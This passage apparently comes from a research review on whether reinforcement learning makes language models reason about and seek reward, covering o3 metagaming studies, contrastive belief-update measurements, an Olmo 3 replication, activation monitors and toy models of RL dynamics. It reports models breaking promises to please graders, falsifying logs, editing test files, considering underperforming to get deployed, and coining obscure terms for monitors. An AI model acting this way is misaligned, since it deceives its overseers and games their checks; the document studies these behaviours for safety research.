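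Another control used two versions of a question-and-answer test in which the model knew it was being evaluated. In the first, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In the second, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot over training in the first version, but not in the second.

So RL had not simply taught the model to talk about tests whenever it was in one. In the reversed version, a model whose goal is deployment should try its best whoever is watching, so thinking about the evaluators wouldn't change what it should do. In the original version, the same model has to decide whether to score low on purpose, given the chance that somebody notices.

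The researchers also had the model judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It did not get significantly better at this over the same stretch of training, but it raised the subject of alignment tests ten times as often. Heidari and colleagues found something similar in Olmo 3, which already distinguished tests from real use internally after pretraining. Later training mainly increased how much that distinction affected its output. Both results fit Cotra's prediction that training will get a model to use an ability it already has if reward favors using it.

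It is less clear whether the extra reasoning changed what o3 did. In one test, the model privately answers a survey that will determine what it is allowed to do in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse any upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. Over the training run, the model reasoned more about hidden oversight and considered a wider range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

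Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training tasks during this period, so frequent cheating can't explain the rise. Thinking about how a task will be scored may help a model do the task properly, for example by reminding it to handle unusual inputs that a hidden test might include.

The reasoning also became harder to search. Late in the run, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was scoring or monitoring it. A search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed these references, and the researchers discovered them only by reading many transcripts.

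### What safety training removed

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the results differed widely between tests. In the falsified-log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the impossible software task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the question-and-answer test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

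The improvement in the log test could mean the model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or that it still thought about oversight but no longer wrote this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to tell the two explanations apart. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who worked on the o3 study called this the biggest open question, and said that safety training had "definitely not completely undone" the reasoning about reward.

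Metagaming also turns up occasionally in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. They read only what an automatic monitor had flagged, so they may have missed some cases. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it had been deployed.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

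A model's statements about its grader don't reliably show how much the grader influences it. A model may discuss a grader and then ignore it, or cater to a grader it never mentions. A better test is whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the grader rewarded something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how *reward-seeking* a model is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and changes its behavior according to what it predicts will score well. The grader is whatever scores the model in training or testing, or monitors it in use.

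The researchers trained a belief about the grader's preference into the model's weights instead of stating the preference in the prompt. A capable model may not believe such a statement, or may take it for a test of whether it will put the grader ahead of the user. In one example, GPT-5.5 spotted such a setup and wrote its code the way users wanted. The five-step training procedure uses an effect that Berglund and colleagues had found with invented chatbots, in which a model acts on something it has only read about.

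1. Choose a feature with two exclusive options. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another party, such as the developer, wants loops. Then describe a second world with these preferences swapped.
3. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
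4. Finetune one copy of the model on the documents from each world, using ordinary next-token prediction. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they call the difference the *grader gap*:

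$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses feature $f$. The first copy believes the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite, $\neg f$. The second copy believes the reverse. A positive gap means the model follows what it believes the grader wants more than what it believes the other party wants.

The documents need to include a second party, the developer, because a model may assume that the people it serves want whatever the grader wants. Suppose that believing the grader prefers a completion shifts its log-odds by $g$, and believing the developer prefers it shifts them by $d$. If the documents cover only the grader and the model infers that the developer agrees, the two copies' log-odds will differ by $2(g+d)$. A model that responds only to the developer's preference has $g = 0$, but it would still show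 a gap of $2d$ and look like a reward-seeker. When the documents give the two parties opposite preferences, the gap becomes $2(g-d)$, and the same model scores $-2d$.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments that used one party at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. The gap was about the same whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from it whom the model had learned to please.

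They report most results as a difference in log-odds, because a difference in rates can make large changes near 0% or 100% look small. A rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 46% to 55%, also 9 percentage points, multiplies them by only about 1.4.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, including the early and late stages that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions.

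Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties widened in the grader's favor from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in a set of short Python problems and a test about keeping a promise, but weaker and less certain in a test built around ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises.

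The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints had learned the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them. The flat gaps among the other parties don't fully rule out these explanations, because a model that gives users and the leadership equal weight will show no gap between them however well it has learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined the explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

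Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model can't finish its task without it. The documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, or they swap the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
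|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 and the late checkpoint's by about 68. A second test, with falsified logs, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before reading any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this after many tasks scored by whether the code worked, but reading that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior almost completely. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who favored it.

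In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and that these would fail if it stopped, so it should finish the task. It promised not to use the tool and then used it. The model knew what its developers wanted in this case, so its dishonesty did not come from a misunderstanding.

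This is strong evidence of conditioning, because the two copies of each checkpoint differed only in which documents they had read. It also shows why good behavior in a test can be fragile. The late checkpoint would have looked fairly trustworthy if it had read only that its grader valued honesty, but with a different belief about its grader, it broke nearly nine promises in ten.

However, the checkpoint comparison covers a single RL run of one model and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found that models often failed to recall the documents in more complicated tasks, so the method may be hard to use on the long projects where the claim about outcome rewards matters most.

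### Checks on models with known training

To check that the gap measures what they intended, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, although less than the original gpt-oss-120b did.

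A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained by RL on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed the tests, and both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the other three parties, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15.

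The measurement matched Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership.

The documents never mentioned editing test files, and choosing comprehensions over loops has nothing to do with cheating. Learning only to edit tests should not have made a model more likely to follow the grader's preferences in code style. Rewarding gpt-oss-120b's results with a grader that could be fooled seems to have taught it something more general about pleasing graders. The o3 run suggests that successful cheating isn't necessary for this, since the grader's influence grew there while reward hacking stayed rare.

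### A replication that found no effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 during ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after its RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

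Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker. It is probably much smaller than o3, and its developers probably trained it with less RL on a narrower range of tasks. If attending to graders raises reward mainly when training covers many different tasks and graders, a shorter and more uniform run would reinforce it less. The earlier example of the two reviewers shows the extreme case, where a model that always faces the same kind of grader can do as well with a fixed habit as by attending to the grader.

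The models' starting points also differed. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and training on ranked pairs of answers before its RLVR began. If the example answers used in fine-tuning came from models trained with RL, Olmo could have learned some of their tendency to reason about grading by imitation, leaving less for its own RL to add. Training on ranked answers could also have made Olmo give more weight to what users want. The o3 checkpoints had not yet had the safety training that might have had the same effect.

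The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it. In Kimi K2.5, the gap was small even though the model had learned to edit its own tests. A good check would be to train a version of Olmo 3 to please its grader. If the same documents revealed that behavior, the null result would be much more convincing.

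Other measurements show that RL did change how often Olmo 3 mentions being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured, on five safety benchmarks, how often the model's output mentioned being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, training on ranked answers lowered it, and RLVR raised it again. Of two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in the length of RLVR, the one trained about three weeks longer mentioned evaluation roughly twice as often.

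This doesn't necessarily conflict with vigji's result, because a model can talk more about being evaluated without becoming more willing to favor the grader over its users. Similarly, o3 reasoned more about oversight in the survey test without misbehaving more or less. If both Olmo results hold up, RL with outcome rewards can increase metagaming well before it increases reward-seeking, or without increasing reward-seeking at all. So far, the evidence that ordinary RL makes a model more sensitive to its grader comes mainly from o3.

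### Awareness that models do not write down

Anthropic looked for signs of grader awareness in its models' activations as well as in their written reasoning, and published the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit. A monitor that reads activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. In some of these episodes, the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

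In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions, and checked whether those descriptions mentioned a grader. It distinguished "nominal" awareness, a passive belief that someone would grade the work, from "exploitative" awareness, where the model acts deliberately to satisfy the grader it imagines. Most of what it found looked nominal, but some cases seemed exploitative.

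Both kinds of awareness increased over training, the nominal kind more clearly. The increase was mainly in programming tasks where another model judged the agent's behavior and the risk of exploiting that judge was high. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes, so researchers who rely on what models write may miss much of what the models represent internally. Anthropic measured a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and cautions that training may not have gone the same way in the final model.

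Anthropic tested whether the model's representation of the grader affected its behavior. It compared the model's activations on a short prompt about writing code with those on a prompt that added that the code was part of training and would be graded. It used the difference as a direction for grader awareness, then pushed the activations away from that direction while the model worked.

Three habits became less common:

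- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls;
- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- announcing that it was following the user's instructions.

The model's reward for behavior also fell, and it fell most with the direction that Anthropic built from a prompt about exploiting a judge. So the model was earning reward by conditioning on its grader. The claim about outcome rewards predicts this pattern, although here the reward came from a judge of the agent's conduct as well as from whether its code worked.

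The effects were mostly on how the model presented its work. Anthropic saw little change in how the model solved the problems, and no serious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed grader awareness. It also found little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also have encouraged these habits.

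In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that pretraining gives a model concepts of tests, examiners and success criteria, partly from text about schools, and that RL strengthens whichever of these concepts help it earn reward. This would fit both companies' results. Researchers could test it by removing such text from the pretraining data and seeing whether the same RL still produces grader awareness. None of the experiments on o3, Olmo 3 or Claude did this, so they show how RL changed the models' use of knowledge about graders, but not how much of that knowledge RL created.

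### Whether the models value reward

The contrastive method does not show why a model sides with its grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both kinds of model would behave the same way while a grader was present, and both count as reward-seekers under their definition. According to the o3 researcher who commented on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who saw o3's reasoning first thought that the model simply wanted the reward for the current episode, and so was less worrying. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it may be hard to classify a model this way with confidence.

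The same method might help here with different documents. One copy of a model could learn that its scores are still used to update its weights, and the other that its training has ended and its scores only go into a report. Both copies would care equally about their scores if the model valued approval for its own sake, but the second would care much less if the model wanted to avoid modification.

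## 2025 to 2026: when reasoning about reward spreads during training

Reasoning about graders became more common during o3's RL training, but vigji found no growth in reward-seeking during Olmo 3's. In this period, several researchers proposed general accounts of when RL spreads such reasoning, which could help explain the difference. Most of their work consists of small mathematical models that make clear predictions but have had few tests.

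### Patterns that cause their own spread

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris define a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. One example, which they take from Turner, is a pattern that makes the AI reach for trash whenever trash is in view. This pattern can gain influence without any thought about reward, so the behavioral selection model is compatible with Turner's objection that reward does not automatically produce such thoughts.

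Some patterns are motivations, which favor actions the agent expects to lead to a particular result. To predict which motivations will spread, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram that runs from an agent's actions to its influence on the finished model. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that only wants to write correct code does well, but if some of the tests are wrong, it will get less reward than an agent that also satisfies the wrong tests.

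Whether a motivation spreads during training can depend on how the agent pursues it. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. If it raises the number by passing more tests, the reward used in training also rises, and the motivation spreads. Editing only the log doesn't change the training reward, so it doesn't help the motivation spread.

In this diagram, three kinds of motivation lead to the most reward. An agent could pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It could have a long-term goal and seek reward only to remain in use, which Mallen and Shlegeris call scheming. Or it could have several narrower motivations that together produce the same behavior, such as one for each kind of reward function its developers use.

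Reward can't separate these agents if they act alike in training. Which one training produces then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes a pattern more or less likely. Pretraining is a large part of these priors. Many current models probably finish RL without certain kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

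The argument for general motivations is that a patchwork of narrow ones doesn't cover tasks the agent has never met. If the agent still knows what would score well on such a task, RL will strengthen whichever broad motivation leads it to use that knowledge. Pretraining similarly strengthens a general grammar rule more than a memorized sentence, because the rule helps with more text. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case a small patchwork would be enough.

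### The quantities in "Physics of RL"

In March 2026, *Physics of RL* turned this argument into a mathematical toy model. The model sorts episodes by whether the agent reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. The sorting doesn't depend on whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

For a single environment, let $p$ be the share of episodes with reward-seeking reasoning. Let $s$ be the average reward in those episodes and $\ell$ the average reward in the rest. The expected reward is then

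$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

The post calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill. It calls $\ell$ the local skill because $\ell$ consists of habits that work in one environment and may not work elsewhere. The difference $s-\ell$ is the skill gap. If an agent passes 60% of tasks when it thinks about the grader and 50% when it doesn't, the gap is 0.1.

Training changes all three quantities. One simple way to write this down is to give each of them a log-odds, as in the earlier budget example, and follow the policy gradient. With $z$, $x$ and $y$ as the log-odds of $p$, $s$ and $\ell$, the rates of change are

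$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast each skill improves with practice, which the post calls learnability. Reward-seeking reasoning becomes more common as long as the gap is positive. But each skill improves only in the episodes that use it, so if $p$ starts at 1%, local habits get 99 times as much practice.

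This is why local habits usually win in a single environment. The toy model assumes that both skills can eventually reach the same maximum reward. Local habits tend to reach it while reasoning about reward is still rare. In the extreme case, the agent memorizes a good action for every situation and never needs to represent reward. Reward-seeking can still win if it starts ahead and local habits improve slowly. It can also win when both start level, if it improves quickly enough with practice.

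With more than one environment, the post also considers transfer, which is how much training in one environment changes behavior in another. Both the tendency to reason about reward and skill at doing so can transfer, while local habits usually transfer less. For example, learning to consider what a hidden test might cover helps with many programming tasks, but knowing that a particular shop sells more at weekends helps only in that shop. If the general skill transfers better than the local ones, adding environments has the same effect as making the general skill easier to learn.

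Transfer may also depend on whether the agent can tell the environments apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on a changing mix of objectives can produce generalists, policies that behave differently in each environment, or strategies that keep replacing one another. The result depends on how distinguishable the environments are and how much pressure there is to reuse circuits across them.

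### A worked case

Suppose reward-seeking reasoning appears in 1% of episodes and has a constant reward advantage of 0.1. Suppose also that its log-odds grow by 0.1 per unit of training time. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of one half means even odds, so the time needed to get from one to the other is

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.1} \approx 46.$$

If total training is fixed at 46 units and spread evenly over $N$ environments, a fully general pattern still gets 46 units of practice, because every environment reinforces it. Each local habit gets only $46/N$ units, or 4.6 with ten environments.

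Suppose that each local habit closes the gap at a steady rate over 20 units of practice, after which the share of reward-seeking episodes stops changing. In a single environment, the gap averages 0.05 over those 20 units, so the log-odds rise by only 1, and reward-seeking reasoning ends up in 2.7% of episodes.

| Environments | Practice for each local habit | Gap at the end of training | Final share of reward-seeking episodes |
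|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 23 | 0 | 7% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 0.054 | 26% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.077 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.098 | 49% |

The result depends on the pattern being fully general. If it did not transfer at all, splitting the training across ten environments would leave it at about 1.5% in each, lower than when all the training was in one environment.

### How much the starting share matters

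The worked case assumes that a rare pattern's log-odds grow as fast as a common one's. Biologists make the same assumption in replicator dynamics, which describes how a fitter type spreads through a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for RL with automatically checked answers. In it, the probability of each attempt changes in proportion to that probability times a term for how well related attempts score, plus some noise. The score term weights each related attempt by how often the model samples it, so the growth rate isn't constant.

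A pattern that learns only from its own episodes will therefore start much more slowly. The research group Geodesic notes that in its toy model, each update is proportional to an action's advantage and to the chance of sampling it. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the equation for $z$ has the same effect. With this factor and a constant gap of 0.1, going from 1% to 50% takes about 1,080 units instead of 46.

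The absolute times mean little, since a higher learning rate would shorten them. Their dependence on the starting share matters more. If the pattern starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the time rises to 69 units under the constant-growth rule (1.5 times as long) and to about 10,100 under the slower rule (more than nine times as long). Pretraining largely sets the starting share, so it has far more influence under the slower rule.

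*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting share raised this number by about the same factor.

The post then simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another. It treated each one as a point in an abstract space, with weaker transfer between points that were further apart. The same pattern appeared as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The post rescaled these simulations to keep the numbers manageable, so the results don't predict how many environments a real training run would need.

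Geodesic studied what happens when two patterns earn the same reward. In its model, the more common pattern gets larger updates, so its share grows, whereas constant growth would keep the ratio fixed. In one simulation, an aligned way of thinking and a misaligned one solved the training task equally well but behaved differently elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start came to dominate, and the training results looked identical either way. When the two were equally common at the start, chance could decide the outcome if batches were small.

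In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeded 80% of the time and a hack always succeeded. When the hack started out rare, the agent learned honest work first, but with enough further training it switched to the hack. If a pattern earns more reward, starting out rare may only delay its spread.

A developer might try to lower the starting share by removing text about graders from the pretraining data. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, favors removing descriptions of the specific environments a model will train in. This should make the model less likely to recognize them as places to look for a score, and less skilled at gaming them if it does recognize them.

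Puria is more doubtful about removing general knowledge of how graders work. Models that try to satisfy automatic graders tend to follow them to the letter, but seem to do so less when a person is judging. If a model lacked a clear idea of an automatic grader, training might attach this habit to something broader, and it could spread to work that people judge. Puria thinks the removal could backfire this way, but does not consider it the most likely result.

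### Measuring the pressure

*Physics of RL* argues that existing large training runs probably can't test these toy models, because too many things change at once. It proposes smaller experiments. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model to reason about reward often enough for RL to act on that reasoning. They would then measure the skill gap in each environment, train on each one separately, and check how far the reasoning carried over to the others. Finally, they would train on mixtures of environments and test whether reasoning about reward could spread from a lower starting share when the mixture was more varied.

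Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more formal way to measure such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework breaks down why a trait becomes more or less common during RL and quantifies the training pressures responsible. The researchers, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several RL pipelines and models. They want to use such measurements to test arguments about RL that are now mostly qualitative. One argument they could test is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

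Separating the pressures matters because each one calls for a different remedy. Suppose a model starts mentioning its grader more often in its reasoning when it writes essays. The essay grader may be rewarding whatever those thoughts lead to, in which case the developers should fix that grader. But if the habit came from programming tasks, a better essay grader would do little. Or the thoughts may not increase reward at all, and may appear more often only because the model is rewarded for reasoning longer.

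The contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 fits the hypothesis about variety but is weak evidence for it, because the two models also differ in many other ways. A proper test would give copies of one model the same amount of RL on different numbers of environments.

Brown and Young (2026) tested a related method on a large number of very simple agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in turn. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to find, and recorded which object it reached first.

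The agents had fairly consistent preferences. The researchers used part of the data to score each object, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two stages' goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and the second goal's new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

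To predict these preferences, Brown and Young use what they call latent policy gradients. They replace the network with a few numbers that determine which objects the agent will pursue, and simulate how training would change those numbers. For a stage with one goal, the simulation raises

$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the goal and $h$ is the entropy, which is highest when $\Pi$ is one half. With natural logarithms, $J$ is highest when the log-odds of $\Pi$ equal $1/\tau$. A $\tau$ of 0.5 therefore describes an agent that learns to reach its goal about 88% of the time. Brown and Young report that the method predicts the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

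Their results support describing training with a few numbers, as *Physics of RL* does. They don't test its prediction about variety, because an agent that sees only a maze has no concept of a grader. They do raise the question of whether the order of tasks matters. *Physics of RL* trains on all environments at once, and reports that making tasks gradually harder seemed to give similar results. If early preferences persist in language models as they did in the mazes, a model that learns to think about graders early may keep doing so even after its tasks stop rewarding this.

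### Objections to the toy model

In the discussion of the post *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only skill that is useful across environments. Arithmetic, checking one's work, and finding out how much money or time is left probably generalize well too, so the same mathematics predicts that tracking resources will spread in training with varied tasks and limits. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its analysis would apply equally to seeking power as a means to other ends.

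General skills of this kind could also displace reward-seeking. The toy model counts everything except reasoning about reward as local skill. Suppose instead that checking one's work raises success from 50% to 60% in every environment, and that thinking about the grader also raises it only to 60%. An agent that learns to check its work then gains nothing from thinking about the grader in any environment, and adding more environments doesn't change that.

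Readers also wanted the model to account for the effort of learning and using each skill, which could favor either side. One general skill may be easier to learn than a thousand local ones. But if an agent needs the local skill anyway, thinking about reward may just add work. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect context-specific habits to be faster than reasoning about what earns reward.

Suppose in the worked case that this extra thinking reduces reward by 0.03, perhaps because the developers penalize long answers. The advantage falls to 0.07, and reward-seeking takes 66 units instead of 46 to reach half of episodes. When local habits catch up, the advantage becomes −0.03 and reward-seeking starts to decline. Without that reduction, it would have stayed where it was. Long training on a few tasks could therefore remove reasoning about reward that appeared early.

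Another weakness is that the toy model treats the two skills as independent. An agent that learns a programming library should be able to use it whether or not it is thinking about the tests. *Physics of RL* acknowledges this, and says that reward-seeking would win more easily if it also benefited from local skills. But reward-seeking could also improve local skills. An agent that works out that hidden tests often include empty inputs might form a habit of handling them and no longer need to think about tests, in which case local habits would catch up sooner.

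Finally, an agent might change its motivations by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names reflection and deliberation as the most important things the original account left out. Agents that spend hours on a task have more opportunity for both.

### Other motives that earn the same reward

Even if reasoning about reward spreads as predicted, the agent may be pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that whatever makes reward-seeking plausible also makes a wider family of motives, called fitness-seeking, plausible. A fitness-seeker pursues its own influence on how the model behaves once deployed, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward.

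For example, one agent might care only about the return that follows its current action, while another cares about the reward for the whole episode. With a single reward at the end and no discount for delay, these quantities are equal, so the agents act identically and their behavior in training does not distinguish them. Under other rewards, they can behave differently. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1.05 ten steps later, and training discounts rewards by 10% per step. The agent that cares about returns takes the action because its return is about 0.63, but the agent that adds up undiscounted reward over the episode does not, because the action lowers its total by 0.05.

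A different kind of fitness-seeker wants to keep its influence by remaining in use, and will give up reward to do so. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish it from an agent that wants reward for the current episode. Developers truthfully offer an agent control over its own reward inside an isolated system. The agent that wants reward should accept if it believes the offer, even if accepting means it won't be deployed. The agent that wants influence should refuse. If developers discard every model that accepts, they may select for agents that want influence or don't believe such offers.

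An agent that wants reward mainly needs to know how its grader judges its work, while one that wants to stay in use also needs to know how developers decide which models to release and what would make those developers suspicious.

An agent that does care about reward on the episode has more reason to gain power over people when its task is longer. Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, which could span many conversations. If an agent gets its reward after building one piece of software, it has little time to gain power first. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, gaining power becomes a much more plausible way to secure the reward.

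## 2025 to 2026: training that changes what is rewarded

If longer episodes give an agent more reason to gain power, developers could keep the long task but stop rewarding early actions for what happens much later. This would also test whether outcome rewards push agents to track budgets and overseers. If they do, agents trained on the same tasks with a different reward should track them less, or track different things. Few experiments have measured this directly. Most record how often a model misbehaves, which can fall while the model's knowledge of budgets and overseers stays the same.

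### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Outcome-based feedback covers only the final answer, while process-based feedback covers each step of the reasoning. One version learned by RL from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions that people had written out.

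The two versions got about the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions that reached the right answer, human checkers found a mistaken step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator. These last two figures are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The outcome reward had reinforced some bad reasoning because it happened to produce the right answer.

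Outcome data can still teach a model to judge individual steps. The researchers trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the final results it had learned from. When RL used this model's scores as the reward instead of final-answer correctness, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a mistake fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The study measured reasoning errors on problems that involved no resources to manage and nobody to persuade.

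An agent scored at every step can still learn to act for the sake of later rewards, because ordinary RL credits each action with all the rewards that come after it. If the agent wins over its reviewer at step 3, that action gets credit for every lenient score that follows. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in one version of their training by treating each step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, a reward model trained on human judgments of steps rated them, and the model continued from the highest-rated one.

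### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a general method for training agents. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method makes two changes to ordinary RL:

1. The update for each action uses only the reward for that step, so nothing that happens later can reinforce it.
2. An overseer adds a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.

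In place of the return $G_t$, the multiplier for the action at step $t$ is then

$$r_t^I + r_t^A,$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r_t^A$ is the overseer's forecast. The task can still take hundreds of steps, and the agent can still prepare for the future, but training teaches it to prepare only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets an undeserved reward by taking two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted a tenth as much as the score for passing the tests.

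Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get the full 0.1 for correctness, and the agent's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 95% of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.60 = 0.70 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to prefer either kind unless the overseer's score also covers thoroughness.

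In ten runs of each method, ordinary RL learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its code did worse on good held-out tests. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from how far back training carried the reward. Agents trained with both methods tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

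### Hidden information in a loan application

The second experiment comes closer to measuring what an agent keeps track of. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant had money left over predicted it only 70% of the time. Nationality therefore had a high value of information for the final decision.

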